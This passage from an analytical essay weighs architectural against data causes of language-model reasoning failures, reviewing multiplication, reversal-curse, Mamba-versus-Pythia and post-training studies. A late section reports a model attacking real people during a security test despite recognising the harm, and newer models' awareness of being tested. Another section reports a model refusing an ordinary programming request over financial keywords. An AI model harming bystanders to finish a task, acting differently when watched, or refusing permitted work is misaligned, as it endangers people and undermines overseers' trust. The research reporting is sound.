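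One of Keshet's examples does concern competence. A model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two. The statements need not conflict, since a duty can have exceptions, just as R1 and R2 can both belong to the park's rules. If the model cannot say which applies, that is a reasoning error that researchers can test for and try to train away. Success would not change Keshet's conclusion that responsibility remains with the people and institutions that build and use the model.

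## Telling architectural causes from causes in the data

When a model wrongly turns away the escorted ambulance, it is easy to think of an explanation in its architecture and another in its training data. The usual argument for an architectural cause has three premises:

1. Models fail at a task.
2. They still fail after developers make them larger and train them on more data.
3. A theorem limits what the architecture can do on that task.

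The third premise is the weakest part of the argument that the architecture causes the failure, because the theorem and the test rarely cover the same conditions. Most of the theorems described above concern a single pass, inputs that grow without limit and perfect accuracy. In a typical test, a model that can write out its reasoning answers a few hundred problems of moderate length. A theorem can explain the result only if it applies to that model's layers, vectors and written steps at the length tested.

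An architectural cause would also have to account for enough of the errors. Peng and colleagues' minimum error rate, 4.5% in the earlier example, applies only to a single attention layer. Even if it applied to a whole model, it would explain little of a 40% error rate.

The second premise is often weaker than it looks, because "more data" usually means more of the same kind. Ten times as many gate records from a park without wardens would still contain no escorted ambulances. The training experiment in *The Deterministic Horizon* used only one small model and 5,000 examples.

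The second and third premises can also conflict. Larger models usually have more layers, so if too few layers were the problem, larger models should handle longer inputs, as Vompa and Tammet's did. If models start to fail at the same input length regardless of how many layers they have, that is evidence against a limit set by the number of layers.

The argument for a cause in the data has two premises:

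1. Some setting of the architecture's weights solves the task.
2. A model with that architecture succeeds after training on better data.

The first premise, that suitable weights exist, proves little by itself, because they nearly always exist for inputs of limited length and training may not find them, as with parity. The second, that the same architecture succeeds after training on different data, is much stronger evidence. Deveci and colleagues' small model is an example, since training more than tripled its score on constructing arguments. This shows that no structural limit prevented the model from solving the cases it solved. It does not show that the data alone caused the earlier failures, because a different architecture might have succeeded with the original data.

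### When both explanations are right

Suppose one architecture needs 1,000 examples of escorted ambulances to learn R4, another needs only 10, and the gate records contain 100. The first architecture fails to learn R4. Either switching to the second or collecting 900 more examples would fix this, so the architecture and the data are both causes.

Such cases arise because an architecture's inductive bias affects how much data it needs. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and transformers do not, and Canon layers let a transformer learn longer chains from the same data.

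Architectural causes and causes in the data can be clearly separated only in extreme cases. If no setting of the weights can give the right answer in the steps allowed, better data cannot help. If the data do not determine the answer, as when a model has seen neither R4 nor any escorted vehicle, a different architecture could succeed only if it happened to be biased towards the right rule. For failures between these extremes, it is more useful to ask which change would fix the error and what that change would require.

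The reversal curse shows how hard the causes can be to separate. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". Zhang cites an experiment in which models learned 1,000 fictional statements almost perfectly in the original direction but answered only 7% of the reversed questions. Song and colleagues call this a fundamental failure and report that researchers attribute it to training models to predict text in one direction. They also report that BERT, which can use the words on both sides of a gap, does not have the problem. Adding reversed or rearranged sentences to the training data reduces it. So the training objective, the architecture and the data may all play a part.

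The reversal curse also shows how a failure caused partly by data can persist as models get larger. Song and colleagues cite an argument that scaling will not overcome the curse because of Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare. A rare fact may appear in the training text in only one direction.

Zhang replies that balancing the two directions would teach a model two separate patterns but not the logical relation between them. Researchers could test this by adding reversed sentences for half of the facts and then asking reversed questions about the other half. If accuracy rose on those questions too, the model would have learned something more general than the added sentences.

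### What the strongest architectural case demonstrates

Unlike most work of this kind, Zhang's *Comprehension Without Competence* (July 2025) proposes a mechanism. It makes three claims and illustrates them mostly with Llama 2, a model from 2023.

The first is that a token's starting vector mixes all the contexts in which the token appears. Llama 2 continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Its vector for "10" was also closer to its vector for "1" than to that for "9". These observations show that numbers carry associations from ordinary text, but later layers may still be able to set those associations aside when the question is about arithmetic. Zhang also predicts that a model trained only on arithmetic would arrange its numbers more regularly. If so, much of the problem comes from the data.

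In the second claim, Zhang argues that attention only averages what is already in the input, so the position-wise networks must produce any new result, such as 3,354 for 43 × 78. Zhang adds that these networks cannot multiply exactly. But attention averages value vectors, which the model computes from the input using learned weights, so the result can point in a new direction. Exact multiplication is also unnecessary when the model only has to choose a token, because an internal estimate of 3,354.3 is close enough to identify the right whole number.

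Zhang accepts that position-wise networks could approximate multiplication over a limited range, but argues that training makes them memorize answers instead, which is a claim about learnability. To support a stronger claim, Zhang mistakenly states that multiplication lies outside TC0. Chiang lists it among the problems inside TC0, so the theorem does not supply the missing third premise.

Zhang also found that Llama 2's internal vectors became steadily more similar to the final one from layer to layer, and interpreted this as the gradual assembly of memorized patterns. A network that ran an algorithm over several layers could show the same trend.

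The third claim is that models store explanations of a procedure separately from the ability to carry it out. Zhang compared Llama 2's vectors for three kinds of text about the same 250 arithmetic problems: explanations of the method, equations, and word problems with their answers. The explanations clustered separately from the other two. But explanations and equations contain different words and symbols, so their vectors could differ even if the model used some of the same internal steps for both. A better test would alter the activity involved in explaining a method and check whether the model's calculations changed too.

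The most informative experiment tested newer models on multiplication without tools. In one condition, the models had to answer directly. In the other, the prompt divided the problem into steps. These are the shares of correct final answers, with about 20 problems for each model and length when the steps were supplied:

| Problem | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five digits, direct answer | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
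| Five digits, steps supplied | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Ten digits, direct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten digits, steps supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the five-digit problems, two of the models got nearly all the multiplications right once they had a procedure to follow, so without it they had failed to use an ability they already had. On the ten-digit problems, the same two models got at least 95% of the intermediate steps right but made a mistake in every final addition. Zhang argues that dividing the work further would introduce new points of failure, but does not report testing this. When the prompt did not forbid tools, the models used them and got every answer right.

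For logic, Zhang compares language models with a far smaller system designed to learn logical rules. In a task of working out who was whose uncle, the language models scored between 0% and 49% and the smaller system scored 85%. The language models also failed when the family relations were given as tables of true and false values, which Zhang takes as proof that scarce training data was not the cause. But the systems differed in training as well as architecture, and a clear table does not make up for a lack of training on such problems.

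However, Zhang also cites a transformer with 67 million weights, trained from scratch on clean artificial data, that applied causal rules better than language models with billions of weights. The larger models were also transformers, so the result suggests that training rather than architecture made the difference.

The evidence that these failures survive scaling has not held up well either. Zhang cites OpenAI's o3, which scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out and combining unfamiliar rules. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That score does not measure what a model can do in a single pass, but it shows that the earlier failure was not permanent for language-model systems.

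Zhang's experiments show that 2025 models could describe procedures that they carried out unreliably without tools. At one point, Zhang attributes this to the "architecture-training paradigm combination". The evidence supports that explanation much better than the claim that training data is not to blame.

### From a survey to a headline

Song and colleagues' February 2026 survey covers a much wider range of failures. It shows that similar errors recur across models and tasks, but its explanations come from many separate studies and rarely single out the architecture. For example, it traces counting mistakes to how software splits text into tokens, how models encode position, and the contents of the training data.

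Song and colleagues classify the main normative failures in their survey as limitations in particular applications, not as fundamental failures. Models sometimes give contradictory ethical judgments when a question is reworded, or misjudge social norms. The survey reports that many researchers attribute these failures to a lack of stable internal representations of ethical principles, and that post-training often improves moral behaviour only superficially.

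Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* presents the survey as evidence that architectural constraints may limit how intelligent current AI can become. The article joins two passages from different parts of the survey, making "an inability of holistic planning and in-depth thinking" seem to explain reasoning failures in general. In the survey, this phrase explains only failures to combine several pieces of knowledge, and the survey adds in the next sentence that a chain of thought helps.

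Song told Live Science that scaling alone was unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures, and that progress might require new architectures, better training for robustness and other changes. This is more cautious than the article's opening. The article also quotes Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the limits of transformers are already clear and calls step-by-step reasoning "a trick". Writing out the steps did fix many of the errors described here, whether or not it counts as real reasoning.

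### Changing the architecture but not the data

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared five pairs of small language models. One model in each pair was a transformer from the Pythia family, and the other was Mamba, the state-space model described earlier, which has no attention. Both were roughly the same size and had trained on the same text.

The researchers first asked the models about 111 simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. They then asked again after giving them a short text that contained a false answer, such as Sydney. The last two columns show how often the models repeated the false answer when the text was 31 lines long.

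| Size (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts Pythia knew | Facts Mamba knew | Pythia repeated falsehood | Mamba repeated falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 5 | 15 | 38.4% | 36.9% |
| 410M / 370M | 41 | 54 | 94.6% | 50.8% |
| 1B / 790M | 27 | 97 | 97.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 | 105 | 96.4% | 29.4% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 | 103 | 95.5% | 76.3% |

The smallest models often could not find the planted answer, so Sadi and colleagues draw no conclusion from that pair. In the other four pairs, Mamba adopted the falsehood much less often. Mamba had learned more facts, but this does not explain the whole gap, which remained when the researchers counted only facts that both models had learned.

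Poor reading might explain part of the gap between the Mamba and Pythia models. To check, the researchers planted true answers to questions that a model had got wrong. In the longer texts, the 790M Mamba model found all 14 planted answers, but the 370M model found only 43 of 57, while its Pythia counterpart found 68 of 70. The 1.4B Mamba model, which had the largest gap, was tested on only six answers and found four. The paired models also differ in ways other than attention, including some training settings.

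Whether the transformers made a mistake is also debatable. The prompt included two worked examples with an instruction to answer only from the text. By that standard, "Sydney" was the right answer, and Mamba often failed to follow the instruction. Following the text closely can help a model apply rules. A model given R4 should admit the escorted ambulance even if, in its training text, floods are a strong reason to keep vehicles out.

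Sadi and colleagues also conclude that removing attention leaves recall from memory unchanged. They tested this with 200 hard factual questions, but only on the 2.8B pair, and each model got three right. Scores that low could hide a real difference. The table suggests that recall of easier facts did differ, since Mamba recalled more of them at every size, including 97 against 27 in the third pair.

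The experiment is good evidence that architecture affects how much models rely on a text rather than on what they learned in training. It used the same training data throughout, so it cannot show whether architecture or data matters more, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

Their second experiment shows how a successful repair can suggest the wrong cause. They took 111 answers in which a model had made a false statement and then built on it, replaced that statement with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with further errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different false statement reduced errors about as much, and when the models were asked the original questions afresh, they got only 2 of the 111 right. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models knew the truth but were stuck with their first mistake.

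### Changing the data but not the architecture

Post-training data usually come from many separate collections, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) investigates what else models learn from these collections. It mainly studies Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose post-training data are public.

One collection in Tülu 3's training data teaches the model to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of its examples concern inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane and an answer explaining that he did not. After this training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked a question of the same form. It had learned to reject such claims without learning when they were true, much as a model might learn the flood rule without the exception for escorts.

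Murray and colleagues then trained new versions with different numbers of these examples. Removing the examples made the model deny fewer true facts, as did keeping them and adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. All the versions still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The error changed with the data while the architecture stayed the same, which is strong evidence that the data caused the error.

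Another experiment shows how data can cause an error that looks like a limit on the number of steps. Tülu 3's training included tasks with headings such as "Context:" that called for very short answers. When researchers put 1,500 logical reasoning questions into the same format without asking for short answers, Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which is also a transformer, was barely affected. Tülu 3 had learned to stop reasoning when given that format, though someone who saw only its short, wrong answers might blame the limits of a single pass.

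The same study found similar errors in commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 5 + 8 = 13 incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request, apparently because it contained financial terms such as "invoice" and "voucher". Outside researchers cannot trace these errors to particular training examples because the data are not public. The retraining experiments did not include reinforcement learning, which can strengthen or weaken what a model learned earlier.

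The same method could test Park and colleagues' suspicion that models learn their keyword bias from instructions. Researchers would train versions of a model on data with fewer instructions that contain "must" and "should", or with more harmless uses of these words.

### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

A model can also judge an act correctly when asked and still do the wrong thing. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected with the test, although it caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

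The model could therefore recognise the harm, so an inability to do so cannot explain its conduct. While working on the task, it often concluded that the people were simulated and gave invalid reasons. But AISI (2026) reported that telling the model the target was real and unconnected with the test did not make it act less often.

One possible explanation is that the model does not apply its judgment during a long task. Another is that it takes the harm into account but gives more weight to finishing the task, which is closer to Sarma's concern about rewards. Researchers could begin to separate the two by having the model judge each act just before carrying it out. If it then stopped, it had probably not been applying its judgment before, whereas carrying on would make the second explanation more likely.

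Neither explanation requires a structural limit. Newer Claude models acted this way less often, which suggests that training can change the behaviour. But their outputs also more often included statements that the model was being tested, so their behaviour might differ when a situation appears real. In any case, a high score on questions about obligations is weak evidence of how a model will act.

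### Which change points to which cause

It makes sense to check the answer key first, since some apparent errors are reasonable readings of an unclear question, and then to try the changes that require the least training. Extra steps and tools don't change the weights, while new data require more training and a new architecture usually requires training from the beginning.

Each test should change only one thing, unlike the harness for the hard tax cases, which added steps and tools together. Tests of new training data should also include unfamiliar kinds of cases, because the model may have learned only a new shortcut.

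| Change | Keep the same | If the error disappears | If the error remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow more written steps | Weights and tools | The model could already do the task with more steps. There may be a structural limit on single passes, but only a proof can establish it. | The model may have misunderstood the rules, or never learned a reliable method. |
| Add a tool, such as a solver | Weights and number of written steps | The model understood the problem well enough to use the tool, and probably had trouble with the work the tool took over. | The model probably chose the wrong rule, recorded the facts wrongly or misused the tool. |
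| Improve the training data | Architecture, training method and number of steps | There is no structural limit on the cases solved, and the old data were at least part of the cause. | The new data may still be unsuitable or too few, or training may not find good weights. This is only weak evidence of a structural limit. |
| Change the architecture | Data, model size, training method and number of steps | The old architecture was part of the cause. It may have had a structural limit, or only needed more data. | The architectures may share a weakness, or the data may not determine the answer. |
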